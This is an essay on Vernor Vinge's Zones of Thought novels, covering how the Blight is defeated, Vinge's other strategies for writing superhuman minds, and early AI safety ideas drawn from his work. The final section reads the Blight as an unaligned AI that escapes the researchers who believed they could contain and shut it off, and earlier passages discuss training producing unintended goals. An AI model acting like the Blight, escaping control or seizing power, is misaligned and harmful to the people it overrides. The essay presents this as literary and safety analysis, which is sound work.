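The boundary continues outward through the Beyond. Pham says it may rise far enough to enter the Transcend and seal up the Blight where it is, as he thinks must have happened the last time. The Blight understands what is happening and races to prevent it. It loses because the space around it becomes a place where no mind of its kind can run, not because anyone finds a mistake in its reasoning or beats it in an argument. The people in the story bring the weapon to the right place, protect it and give it a guide, but they could never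 have invented it themselves.

### Does the book earn this ending?

Several of Vinge's draft readers didn't think so. In a note beside an earlier chapter, he listed five sets of initials, including his friend hld's, next to the words "deus ex machina ending". The phrase, from ancient Greek theatre, means a rescue by a god or other outside force that the plot hasn't prepared for. Vinge thought such an ending might be even worse than one that settled nothing.

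In the same set of notes, hld suggested that the characters find something on the refugee ship that the "god-fragment" in Pham could recognise and use against the Blight. It might be a virus or send a message to some being capable of moving the Zones. This is very close to what Vinge eventually wrote. The note suggests that he had already thought of the great surge but hadn't yet connected it firmly to the children's ship or to Pham.

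He then went back and added foreshadowing. The notes contain reminders to show the mould earlier, mention weapons hidden in archives, and clarify an old Skroderider legend that Pham refers to at the end. In the final version, a careful reader has many of the clues. The copies in the prologue wonder whether the archive contains an antidote. Blueshell brings a rumour that the refugees have taken something the Blight needs. When Ravna plans her journey, there are already reports on the Net of unusual activity along the boundary of the Slow Zone, and the boundary later sweeps over her ship. Everyone knows from early in the book that a Power can't live in the Slow Zone.

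The reader can't foresee the scale of the surge, or that something greater than the Powers will answer. Vinge seems to have known this. After the scene of Pham's death, he imagined a suspicious reader complaining that the author had "already pulled one Power beyond the Powers rabbit out of the hat" and might now also bring Pham back to life. He also asked whether the ending was still too unexplained, and thought a direct explanation would make it seem less improvised.

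So the objection is partly right. The method of the Blight's defeat follows from the first rule of the setting, and the characters sacrifice a great deal to make it possible, but the force that moves the boundary comes from outside everything the book has described. This was hard to avoid, because Vinge had put the Blight so far above his characters that a human plan to destroy it would have been unbelievable, and a defeat by another ordinary Power would have left the next Blight just as dangerous. Amy Harlib, in Strange Horizons, praised the ending's suspense, surprises and "bittersweet satisfaction". The bitterness helps, because a rescue that does this much damage doesn't seem too convenient.

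### The cost

The characters can't count the surge's victims, though summaries of the novel usually say that it wrecks thousands of civilisations and kills trillions of people. When Ravna asks how high the surge will go, Pham guesses a thousand light-years or ten thousand. She thinks of the trillions of people living peacefully above them, and then of Countermeasure as "a savior that was going to kill a million civilizations". The change is permanent, so ships caught between the stars will never regain their drives, and any settlement that needs the Beyond's automation to stay alive will have to manage without it.

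The deaths occur because the Slow Zone has to pass through the inhabited Beyond to get from Countermeasure, at the Bottom, to the Blight, in the Transcend. The novel doesn't suggest that Pham could have destroyed the Blight with a smaller surge.

Pham's best defence is that the alternative was worse and would never have ended. According to Sandor, other Perversions had been almost as powerful, but this one didn't change or lose interest. Sandor feared a "stable necrosis", with the Blight as the only mind left in the High Beyond. If the Blight also keeps its victims conscious, as it did Greenstalk, those living under it may be suffering something worse than death, and new people would have suffered it for as long as the Blight lasted. After the surge, people can still live in the new part of the Slow Zone, and other species can eventually move outward again, as they seem to have done after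 the earlier Blight.

This argument depends heavily on the Blight being permanent. If it had faded after a decade or so, as the trading union on the Net expected, waiting would have saved far more lives. The evidence that it wouldn't fade is fairly good, since it had survived in storage for billions of years and had prepared an entire species to serve it when it returned. But Sandor described its own reconstruction as speculation, and Pham gets his certainty from the godshatter and Countermeasure, which nobody else can question.

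The Alliance gave the same kind of reason for bombing Sjandra Kei, that killing billions would stop the Blight from taking everyone else. Pham, unlike the Alliance, is right about the threat and isn't targeting the people he kills. But the surge kills far more people than the Alliance did, and without warning. Ravna had refused to reveal the secret of the skrodes because doing so might kill billions. Nobody asks her about the surge, and Pham has already begun it by the time she understands what he is doing.

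## Vinge's other stories and their ways around the same problem

The Blight loses because no Power can exist in the Slow Zone, and the same rule let Vinge write the novel. He solved the problem differently in other stories. Before *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he tried removing the superhuman minds from the story. In later books, he wrote about a future where they never arrive, a year just before they might arrive, and people who have lost the tools that made them nearly superhuman.

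*Vinge's Law*, an article on writing characters more intelligent than their author, credits Vinge with advising writers either to keep superhuman minds out of sight or to deal with them only after some catastrophe has reduced them to a human level. Vinge thought most of his colleagues were doing something similar. He told Blaschke that in hard science fiction you can often see the author introducing whatever keeps the background intelligible. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he estimated that about half of modern interstellar adventures had posthuman or transhuman beings in the background, and he counted almost all his own work among these stories.

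### Arriving too late

*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) is the sequel to *The Peace War*, which introduced the bobble, an unbreakable mirrored sphere inside which time stops. Varga (1987), in *Put government in a museum*, calls bobbles a sort of one-way time machine, since people inside come out later without having aged. In the 23rd century, everyone who isn't in a bobble disappears. The few hundred people left emerge at different times to an empty Earth and use more bobbles to travel forward together until there are enough of them to found a colony, about fifty million years after our time.

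None of them saw what happened. Some call it the Extinction and blame aliens, ecological collapse or nuclear war. The *Introduction* to the scholarly book *Singularities* (2013) quotes a character who thinks nobody died. By 2200, he argues, people could increase human intelligence, and by the middle of that century they could probably achieve any goal anyone could state without contradiction. Fifty years later there would still be goals, "but not what we could understand." The *Introduction* treats this as the only remaining explanation. Vinge certainly favours it, but his characters have little evidence except the trend before the disappearance.

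They do know how fast things were changing towards the end. A reader commenting on Jo Walton's *Murder in deep time* (2009), who warned that the details might be wrong, remembered two couples who had entered their bobbles a few months apart. The first had spent their life savings on the best equipment available. The second had picked up supplies at a local shop, as if for a camping weekend, yet their equipment was far better, and the first couple hated them for it. This is a good way to show technology accelerating, because the author only has to describe what each couple bought.

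The plot is a murder mystery. When the colonists make one of their jumps, somebody leaves Marta Korolev outside, and she lives alone on the empty planet until she dies. Wil Brierson, the policeman who investigates, has an undeserved reputation as a great detective because his son wrote novels about him after he vanished. Marta's diary holds the key to the murder, and Walton, herself a science fiction novelist, thinks it is also what makes the book worth rereading.

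Vinge could solve the crime in *Marooned in Realtime* because a human being committed it for human reasons. He didn't try to solve the larger mystery of the Singularity, which he couldn't have explained in the same way. The novel leaves his prediction about the Singularity intact and doesn't require him to imagine what a superhuman mind would do. But no such mind acts in the story, and the characters can only guess at the most important event in human history, which has already happened.

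### From time to space

In his afterword to *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge wondered whether alien species had already gone through the same change, and whether this was why we hear nothing from them. He later called this silence, known as Fermi's paradox, the spatial counterpart of the Singularity, since we can't tell what is out there, just as we can't tell what is coming. The Zones use the same parallel. In Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, he said they turn the Singularity "into something spacial rather than temporal", with a different stage in each Zone.

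Vinge worked out the idea of the Zones in "The Blabber" (1988). According to a Kirkus Reviews piece on his collected stories (2010), writing the story taught him to "turn extrapolations sideways". A writer who wants more capable minds ordinarily has to set the story further in the future, and at some point nobody can follow it. With the Zones, the writer can set it farther from the galaxy's center instead. Vinge told Lightspeed that this let him put several kinds of hard science fiction in one universe, which he could otherwise have done only as a progression in time.

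Vinge took a cautious approach in "The Blabber." *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017) describes its setting as a colony in the Slow Zone whose settlers came from the American Great Lakes region. The hero is a university student with an unusual pet, and both turn out to be more important than they seem. The story introduces the Tines as well as the Zones. The setting let Vinge try out both ideas at novella length without portraying a Power directly, a harder task he took on only in the novel.

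### A future in which AI never comes

*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place entirely in the Slow Zone, tens of thousands of years before *A Fire Upon the Deep*. None of its characters know that the Zones exist. People have had computers for millennia, but none has become intelligent, and "the Failed Dreams" is their name for AI and the other things they could not invent. In Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* (1999), Vinge said he thought most people believed in this kind of universe, where computers keep improving but there are always things they can't do.

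Vinge had an explanation for this that doesn't need the Zones. In the USENIX talk he proposed, half seriously, a counterpart to Moore's Law, the observation that the power of computer chips doubles every couple of years. He suggested that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Each time the hardware became a thousand times better, the software would improve by only the same fixed amount. Exponential progress in chips would then produce slow, steady progress in what people could do with them.

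In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described how this might happen. Large software projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Customers stop paying for faster hardware because nobody can make good use of it, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law fails even though no physical limit is in sight. Research into new materials then stagnates, partly because it needed the better computers. In 2040, old programmers wander around their retirement homes asking where the Singularity is. Vinge told Lightspeed that this talk was the background to the novel, and he still thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

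The talk also cites the prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky*, as an example of a long future in which civilisations repeatedly collapse and recover. This supports the suggestion in Vinge's notes that Slow Zone civilisations don't last long enough to build a machine equal to a human. After each collapse, the successors dig through thousands of years of old software instead of starting again. A reader who has never heard of the Zones can still find the lack of AI believable.

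Vinge still needs something in the story that can do AI's work, and he uses people. Two human expeditions reach a planet of spiderlike aliens and fight. The winners, the Emergents, use a technique called Focus, in which they infect specialists with a managed form of a brain disease. Survivors can think about almost nothing except their specialism. The Focused translate, write programs and analyse data far better than any machine in the Slow Zone. They are slaves, and the Emergents can't always reverse the process.

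Walton's *A Finite Future* points out that when the Spiders come across the Focused, they naturally take them for AIs in revolt. The Spiders are going through their first technological explosion and haven't yet learned what is supposed to be impossible. Pham Nuwen, who is younger here, wants to found an interstellar empire, and Focus might have given him the automation to hold it together. He gives up the plan because it would require too great a sacrifice, and accepting Focus is a large part of that sacrifice.

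A reader in 2026 is likely to notice how much the Focused resemble large language models. Both can hold a conversation about a task that no ordinary program could manage, and people use them for much the same jobs. They also have similar faults, including confident inventions and a tendency to pursue their assigned goals in ways nobody wanted. But Vinge used human brains because such machines were impossible in his setting, so he wasn't predicting them. Focus is horrifying because each of the Focused is still a person, one who once had other interests.

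Focus also suited Vinge as a writer because it narrows a mind and makes it work harder without raising it to another level, so the Focused never think anything that he couldn't follow. The prequel has no superhuman mind, only hints that some of the planet's strange materials came from the Beyond. Using the same universe as the first book caused a more mundane problem. Vinge wrote the prequel during the seven years in which the World Wide Web took off, but he told Salon that he had to avoid anything like the Internet. Otherwise the earlier period would have had a better network than the Net of *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

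### Stopping just before

*Rainbows End* (2006) has no Zones or stasis. It is set in San Diego around 2025, when people wear computers in their clothes and contact lenses, and medicine has cured some cases of Alzheimer's disease. An intelligence officer, Alfred Vaz, is secretly developing mass mind control because he believes that cheap weapons will soon let any angry person destroy a country. In *Shaun Farrell interviews Vernor Vinge* (2006), Vinge said that the trends in the book might eventually cause something abrupt, "but we don't really see that happen in this story."

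Vinge comes closest to a superhuman character with Rabbit, who appears only as an image in virtual spaces and may be an AI. He told Farrell that the text doesn't settle whether Rabbit is one. He also explained why Rabbit nearly always looks like a rabbit, which is foolish for somebody the authorities are hunting. To escape modern surveillance, a being would have to change its appearance and habits so thoroughly that no pattern remained. Human readers then couldn't recognise it from one scene to the next, so Vinge gave Rabbit a trademark, which is also a weakness that a more capable being presumably wouldn't have.

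Another of Vinge's methods in this book was to build something larger than a human mind out of people. In the climax, about 25 Marines look after the whole south-western United States, supported by thousands of analysts. MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* describes these analysts as free-floating swarms that can sift a thousand conjectures at once but also collapse into arguments about procedure. Vinge told Farrell that Rabbit is in a way just an extreme case of what the ordinary characters already do. An author can write such a swarm because each member thinks at human speed and has human quarrels. This may be his most realistic method, though a crowd of analysts is still closer to a very good organisation than to a Power.

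The near future was also hard to write about because real events could overtake the story. Vinge spent about five years on the book, and he told *Locus* in 2008 that events had threatened to make it look silly before he turned it in. In one subplot, a project shreds a university library in order to scan it. While he was writing, Google began scanning libraries without shredding anything. Vinge had one character say he thought people had already done this, so that another could explain the difference. In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (McCauley, 2009), he complained that the novel was passing from crazy to blasé painfully fast. He had hoped to settle what Rabbit was in a sequel, but he never published one.

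Charles Stross went past the point where Vinge stopped and tried what Vinge, in the USENIX talk, called "the nearly impossible". In *Accelerando*, superhuman minds dismantle the inner planets to build swarms of computers around the Sun, and the characters who remain more or less human move to the outer solar system and then farther away. Stross shows much more of the change than Vinge does, but once it is well under way, he also keeps his human characters at a distance from the most advanced minds. This separation resembles the Zones, though no law of physics enforces it.

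### After the tools are gone

*The Children of the Sky* (2011) takes place on the Tines' world two to ten years after *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The frozen children from the High Lab are awake, and some have grown up. They come from a more advanced civilisation than Ravna's, where they used computers that were close to superhuman. Now everyone is in the Slow Zone, and the *Out of Band II* can do little more than a good computer of our own time.

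Vinge told Gizmodo that he had been "overreaching" himself by writing about "people at the edge of a Singularity and beyond". He managed it by following the second half of the advice in *Vinge's Law*. The catastrophe has already happened, and without their machines the children are intelligent young people whom a human author can write. They regard programming by hand as work for small children or idiots. They assume that you get a cure for a disease by asking for it, and they have no idea how hard it is to run an experiment without a computer to do it for them. Vinge asked in Publishers Weekly how young people in such a position could prove themselves to their elders, and many of the children turn against Ravna instead.

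Ravna has a plan for getting back into space. Her ship's library contains thousands of years of work by hobbyists on how to rebuild a technological society, a common problem in the Slow Zone. Programs work out which stages a society can skip as it advances from medieval technology. Ravna gives the Tines telephones long before they could have built a telephone network by routing every call through her ship, which Vinge noted creates a single point of failure. The plan is sensible, but the children would rather have their old tools back.

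This part of the book seems more familiar now than it did in 2011. Many programmers today describe what they want and let an AI write the code, and some would share the children's dismay at having to work without it. Vinge understood that people who grow up with such help might be very capable and still not know how to do the underlying work. He was less interested in whether they should have learned it. The children are right that their old tools were better, but they underestimate the danger of trying to get them back.

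This approach limits the book's scale. Vinge admitted to Lightspeed that it was disappointing that the story never gets into space. The Blight's stranded fleet hasn't arrived, and Ravna believes a dormant form of the Blight is aboard. In *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (Ottinger, 2011), Vinge says nobody knows what happened to the Blight's empire farther out. SF Encyclopedia calls the novel inconclusive, which is fair, since the superhuman danger is thirty light years away throughout and Vinge didn't live to write its arrival.

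### Do the Zones avoid the question?

Vinge expected superhuman minds to arrive soon, yet in his most famous novel they can't exist where most of the characters live. He admitted that the Zones weren't a forecast, telling McCauley that they were "just a fiction to make these stories possible" and Lightspeed that they rested on a "magical assumption".

The complaint is stronger when the Zones are compared with Vinge's other methods. *Marooned in Realtime* also has an impossible device, but the bobble only carries people past the Singularity, which still happens. *Rainbows End* ends before the Singularity and doesn't contradict the prediction. *A Deepness in the Sky* can be read as a serious argument that software might prove too difficult for us. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, physics prevents what Vinge expected to happen to his readers. Ravna's people were born in a region where nobody can build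 superintelligence. They didn't decide against it or find a way to live with it, so the novel doesn't show how a society without that protection might cope.

In the best-known defence, *A Finite Future*, Walton writes that Vinge's belief in the Singularity forced him to think hard for twenty-five years about ways to keep people being people and flying around in spaceships. She compares this to the constraints of verse, which led Robert Frost and John Keats to some of their finest lines. She thinks the belief is "completely kooky" but credits it with producing one of the coolest universes in science fiction.

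Walton is surely right about the invention. A writer content with ordinary galactic empires would have had no reason to think of ships that become less intelligent as they descend, or a trading culture that has given up on progress. The five books also differ greatly, which suggests that Vinge kept looking for new ideas because of the constraint. But this defends the novel as a work of imagination. Walton doesn't expect a Singularity, so it hardly matters to her whether Vinge faced it. A reader who does expect one could agree with her and still feel that he had avoided it.

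*Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that *A Fire Upon the Deep* has much more explicit discussion of superintelligent AI, and much more contact with it, than *A Deepness in the Sky*. It also has much more of both than Vinge's other books. The superhuman minds have left before *Marooned in Realtime* begins, and *Rainbows End* has only one mind that might be superhuman. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Old One and the Blight drive much of the plot, and Vinge could use them because the Zones kept them from ending the story.

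*A Fire Upon the Deep* even contains a Singularity, the awakening of the Blight. It is very close to what Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, called a "hard takeoff", a transition that takes perhaps less than a hundred hours and gives no obvious warning. Vinge had avoided showing such an event in *Marooned in Realtime*, and he didn't attempt it again.

So the charge of evasion is mostly wrong about superhuman minds, which Vinge wrote about more directly with the Zones than without them, but it is right about ordinary human life. The prologue covers only a small laboratory, and Straumli Realm falls offstage. Vinge never wrote a novel about a whole society living through the arrival of superhuman intelligence with nowhere to escape to, although he expected this to happen on Earth by 2030.

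## What early AI safety writers borrowed from the novel

Some of Vinge's readers in the 1990s shared his expectation, and a few of them later helped found the field of AI safety. The best-documented case is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who in 2000 co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He took several words from *A Fire Upon the Deep*, but he got the idea of the Singularity from Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled borrowing the collection from the library and reading on page 47 that the world would "pass beyond our understanding". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the same online debates, first met the idea in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*. Both books came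 out before *A Fire Upon the Deep*, so the novel mostly added vocabulary.

### Powers, the Transcend and Zone Barriers

In November 1996, when he was seventeen, Yudkowsky published a web page called "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996) as an attempt to "forcibly drive home" how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. The page also offered an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

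Two years later, Yudkowsky recalled having been sure that "the Powers will be ethical" and that he would survive and "be upgraded to a Power". The word "Power" is Vinge's, but Old One's treatment of Pham in the novel gives little support for such confidence. By September 1998, Yudkowsky still thought the Powers would be ethical, but he no longer thought this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms.

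By the time of *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) was using "Power" as an ordinary noun. He guessed there that a Power might be able to write a Singularity-capable program for a Mac Plus, a home computer from 1986, though no human could. He also wrote of a "Transcend Point" in the growth of an AI that rewrites its own code. As the AI gets more intelligent, it can make its code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent still. If the gains shrink too quickly, the AI gets stuck. At the Transcend Point, each gain allows another that is large enough to keep the process going.

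*Singularity Analysis* mentions the High Transcend, Old One and the Blight by name. These names are stronger evidence of borrowing than the word "transcend" alone, since other people in the debate spoke of a "transcension". Vinge's novel had made the Singularity a region of the galaxy instead of a time, but Yudkowsky again treated it as something that could happen wherever the computer was.

The clearest borrowing is "Zone Barriers", which Yudkowsky made a general term for anything that would keep superintelligences from taking over the human world, in reality or in a novel. He listed sixteen, judged how plausible each was, and for most named a story it would produce. For example, superintelligences that can easily leave our universe may abandon it to us, as in *Marooned in Realtime*. He gave that a moderate probability. He rated Vinge's actual Zones "Not plausible", but admired the "wonderful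 audacity" with which Vinge had simply imposed them.

Yudkowsky proposed the physics that the novel leaves out. In his account, thinking uses up a basic ingredient of the universe, which he called eganite, and an enormous mind at the galaxy's centre takes nearly all of it. Nobody else can therefore think in the Unthinking Depths, but thinking gets easier farther out. The Blight could kill Old One because it was stealing eganite. Countermeasure either got the central mind to shift its thoughts and smother the Blight, or drained most of the eganite from that part of the galaxy. Yudkowsky didn't believe any of this could happen outside fiction, but Vinge hinted at something similar the same year. He wrote that people might mistake a superintelligence for "just another force of nature" and gave the Zones as his example.

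Another barrier on the list is war between Powers. Yudkowsky introduced it by asking whether "the big boys have wars", a question he credited to Pham, although Old One is speaking through Pham at that point. He imagined rival Powers that each want Earth to develop differently and can block one another. They would prevent any unlikely event that might tip the balance, so Earth would have no geniuses and no Hitlers, and technology would advance slowly.

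On the Extropians mailing list, where people discussed transforming humanity through technology, Damien Sullivan used the Beyond to argue that much of the Singularity had already happened. He wrote that the High Beyond can make things the Low Beyond can't because its physics allows more complex organisation. Rich Western countries have a similar advantage, he argued, because they can rely on trust and contracts. Their companies already make aircraft and software that no single person fully understands.

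None of these arguments depends on the novel, but a few words from it could replace a long explanation for people who had read it. Yudkowsky borrowed Vinge's terms freely because he thought they described something real. He saw Vinge as "the person who noticed" the Singularity rather than its inventor.

### "Thou Art Godshatter"

Yudkowsky borrowed the word "godshatter" from the novel, where it means what the dying Old One leaves in Pham. His essay "Thou Art Godshatter" (13 November 2007) applied the word to all of humanity.

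Natural selection favours genes only according to how many copies they leave, including copies in relatives, a measure biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Yudkowsky asked why selection on this one measure hadn't produced people whose only desire was to increase it. Such people would eat because they knew they couldn't have children without food, and they would give up sweets as soon as sweets did more harm than good. They would have no interest in sex with contraception. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until illness made her more of a burden than a help to the family, and then kill herself.

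He thought such creatures were possible in principle. A creature that wanted descendants would eat even without a separate feeling of hunger, because it would know it needed food to have them. But selection had to build on much simpler brains. No early animal could work out that eating fruit in autumn would give it the fat to survive the winter and breed in spring, so selection favoured brains that found fruit delicious. Animals also came to enjoy other things that tended to go with leaving descendants, such as sex and helping their siblings.

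When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already liked. This was a much smaller change than rebuilding the brain around inclusive fitness, a concept nobody had until the twentieth century. People therefore still want the things their ancestors liked, even when those things no longer lead to children. Yudkowsky's examples include sex with birth control, chocolate and a CD of Bach. He was glad that the single criterion of inclusive fitness had splintered into "a thousand shards of desire". He admitted that selection had also produced the tastes that made him glad, but this didn't bother him.

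By 2007 he had changed his mind about this. In *Singularity Analysis*, he had argued that a growing intelligence would drop arbitrary goals in favour of rational ones, and had put the chance that this became certain at some level of intelligence at 85 per cent. He had accused people who expected their future selves to enjoy chocolate of wishful thinking.

The essay keeps the novel's central picture, in which something unlike a human leaves pieces of its purpose in human beings, who act on them without fully understanding why. Nearly everything else is different. Old One chose what to put into Pham, and the pieces still serve its plan. Natural selection is mindless, and the desires it produced often work against reproduction. Pham was also a person before Old One loaded anything into him, so he can fear losing himself to the godshatter. In Yudkowsky's version, people have no earlier self to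 lose. The desires selection left are what they care about, so they have no reason to want them removed.

If he is right, nobody can give an AI human values by writing down one simple goal. An AI told to maximise pleasure, for example, would be free to sacrifice friendship, discovery and people's wish to run their own lives. The essay's account of evolution also suggests that training can go wrong, because selection repeatedly tested for one thing and produced minds that wanted other things. Developers who reward an AI for helpful answers could likewise end up with one that wants something else that happened to earn rewards during training.

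The comparison with training is the weaker of these points. Natural selection could change brains only through genes, and only according to how whole lives turned out. Developers adjust a model's internal connections directly, and they can test it and train it again. They may still get the wrong result, but we can't infer how often from the history of human desires. Human values vary, but that doesn't mean a machine can't learn them. A language model trained on human writing can already explain why most people would object to a world containing only pleasure, though getting it to act on that knowledge is a separate problem.

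### From a writer's problem to Vingean uncertainty

Vinge's difficulty as a writer also became a technical idea, but through his essays, not the novel. The LessWrong Wiki, part of a forum that Yudkowsky founded, summarises his argument as a rule that one must be at least as smart as an agent to predict it.

In 1996 Yudkowsky had concluded that discussing life after the Singularity was futile. He was more careful in *Singularity Analysis*, where he answered Sullivan's claim that a human with enough time and paper could understand any computation. Yudkowsky imagined a process that no machine with fewer than 10¹⁸ internal states could reproduce. The brain has only about 10¹⁴ synapses, so a person could follow each step without understanding the whole. But he added that the process's observable behaviour might still follow a few simple rules.

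In 2008 he made the distinction more clearly with an example from chess. Suppose a club player watching a world champion play a much weaker opponent has a 40 per cent chance of guessing each of the champion's moves. The chance of guessing forty moves in a row is less than one in a thousand trillion. Anyone who could do it reliably could play the same moves and be as strong as the champion. Yet the club player can be almost certain that the champion will win.

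Uncertainty about the champion's moves differs from uncertainty about a throw of the dice. In "Belief in Intelligence", Yudkowsky imagined replacing the champion with a player who chooses moves at random, in proportion to the observer's probabilities. If the observer gives a move a 40 per cent chance, the substitute plays it 40 per cent of the time. Each move is as hard to predict as before, but the substitute will sooner or later make a bad move that the observer couldn't rule out, and will probably lose to any competent opponent. The champion's moves are surprising because they are better than the ones the observer would have found.

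Yudkowsky and other contributors to Arbital, an online reference site, called it "Vingean uncertainty" when someone is less sure of an agent's actions but more sure of the result. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, notes that the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, didn't know what it would play on any given turn, only that it would try to win. Yampolskiy traces the idea to Vinge's 1993 essay. He also takes one of his epigraphs from what Vinge wrote about "Bookworm, Run!"

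Knowing the result is less useful to a novelist than to an engineer, because the novelist has to write the actions that lead to it. An engineer may be able to approve a design without knowing everything the machine will do. If the machine is more intelligent than its designer, that is the only way to approve it. Arbital called this Vinge's Principle, which also applies to an AI that designs its own successor.

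In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI asked how an AI could justifiably be very confident in a successor more intelligent than itself. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits how far mathematical proof can justify that confidence. Suppose that an AI acts only on what it can prove in some formal system, and that its successor will use the same system. The AI could approve the successor by proving that everything provable in the system is true. But Löb showed that if a system can prove "if P is provable here, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The AI could fully trust only a successor that used a weaker system, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

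*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The method also learns to rely on its own later, better-informed estimates, which suggests how an AI might trust a successor without a complete proof. However, it needs far too much computing to be practical and doesn't specify how to choose actions. The research has had little direct effect on current AI models, which developers train on data rather than derive from axioms.

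### Can anyone predict a superintelligence?

Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes an online debate he organised in 1998. He invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, and Vinge answered them. People had usually told Vinge they doubted machines could ever equal humans, but this group mostly objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom at length. Bostrom thought people could predict some things about a superintelligence from general considerations, for example that it would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought they could predict much more if they knew what it valued, because its technology would let it make the world conform to its values. Its makers should be able to influence those values, so one could argue that forecasting the future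 after the Singularity meant working out what the makers would value. Bostrom imagined a fairly small number of possible futures, one for each plausible set of values. In each, the superintelligence would gradually rearrange all the matter it could reach to produce as much as possible of whatever it valued.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human-level understanding can grasp higher minds in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he defended a milder one, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". He had also come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human, with vast unconscious processes supplying it with extraordinarily good intuitions. Pham is much like this when the godshatter is at work. Vinge also said that he enjoyed speculating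 about superhumans despite his doubts, and that he had made the Zones universe as a "playing field" for it.

Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict a general outcome, but argues that they can't predict all the steps. His proof is that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. This rules out predicting every decision, but not necessarily the few that matter most. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's next move, for example, when only one move is legal.

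Yampolskiy's practical argument is better. A superintelligence could reach any goal in countless ways, most of which would have harmful side effects, and knowing the goal doesn't tell anyone which way it will choose. People can list the legal moves in chess, but Arbital warned that in other settings an AI might succeed by methods that people wouldn't recognise as promising even if they saw them in advance. It compared this to people in the tenth century trying to contain the twentieth. It also noted that chemistry is understood well enough to say that even an extremely intelligent agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions. Yampolskiy concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe.

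Chess is a misleading example here because only the result of a game counts, and losing a queen on the way hurts nobody. People would have to live through the steps a superintelligence took. In the novel, Countermeasure does what its makers intended, but trillions of people die in the process.

Bostrom's forecast also holds only if the makers give the machine the values they intend. In 1998 he thought they would fail only through a serious mistake. Yudkowsky's essay on godshatter gives a reason to think failure could be ordinary. Someone who knew only what natural selection favours would have predicted that people would try to have as many descendants as possible, and would not have expected them to invent contraception.

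## The Blight as a picture of unaligned AI

Yudkowsky's essay describes how a mind could end up with goals that nobody intended for it. The Blight in *A Fire Upon the Deep* is an unaligned AI, meaning that its goals differ from what its makers or other people want. Writers on AI risk seem to have rarely used the story of its escape from the High Lab, even though Vinge wrote it when he expected superhuman machines on Earth within a few decades. Those who did use it drew quite different lessons from it.

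### Who has used the Blight, and for what

The fullest comparison comes from someone who reread the three Zones of Thought novels in 2026, was struck by how much in them seemed to apply to large language models, and took the Blight as a warning. On this reading, the Blight is a superintelligence that wants power and doesn't care what happens to lesser beings. It got loose because the people who found it in an abandoned archive thought it looked safe. They believed they could keep it isolated, learn from it and shut it off if it turned out to be dangerous.

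Most of this is fair, but the researchers didn't set out to study a dangerous mind in a box. In the passages that matt.sh quotes, they reassure themselves that the library "wasn't a living creature" and that the network they are building from its recipes is "surely safe". They did cut themselves off from other worlds. But it is Pham who claims they could simply have stopped, and he wasn't there. They went wrong largely because they didn't notice they were building a mind. AI companies can't make that mistake because they are trying to build one.

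In the 1990s, online readers of the novel were more interested in Powers in general than in the Blight. In September 1998, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that, of Vinge's books, only this one had "Powers of pure AI". The earlier stories were mostly about enhancing human intelligence, which Yudkowsky thought would be slow, because people have to invent the technology, use it on themselves and then invent the next version. He thought an AI that improves itself needs only one step, so a novelist who wants to deal with one "requires a great big Zone". He expected the real Singularity to come from AI, but he didn't mention the Blight.

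Six months later, in March 1999, Yudkowsky still wasn't using the Blight as a warning. When somebody on the list told him that he underestimated "the threat of Powers" compared with nanotechnology and war, he answered that if he had to choose between a Power and ravenous goo (tiny machines that eat everything to copy themselves), he would take his chances on "the benevolence of the Power". He argued that there was a significant chance that a Power would be kind, and no chance that the goo would decide not to eat you. He knew the Blight well enough to have invented a physics for how it was beaten, but it evidently hadn't frightened him much.

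By October 2001, "blight" had become a common noun in Orion's Arm, a collaborative science fiction setting on the web. Kazlev and Bowers (2001), in *Blight*, define a blight as a malign superhuman being that takes control of others to increase its own power and generally turns them into beings like itself. It may be a virus, a fleet of machines or a whole culture with a pernicious belief system. They distinguish blights from "Perversities", which only want to cause damage. The definition doesn't mention Vinge, but the use of both words makes his influence fairly clear. The category is meant for storytelling, not for predicting how real AI will behave.

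Other readers have interpreted the Blight differently. Regehr, writing in 2011, saw it as a warning about computer security. In the novel, bad network security gets entire civilisations wiped out "or worse", and he thought the world had come a lot closer to that since 1992. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* calls the threat a "galaxy-destroying fascism virus". The book supports both descriptions. The Blight gets aboard the frigate through a back door in its code, and on Straum it first takes over the people in charge of security. But a human hacker could do the first and a human dictator the second, so neither reading depends on the Blight being an AI.

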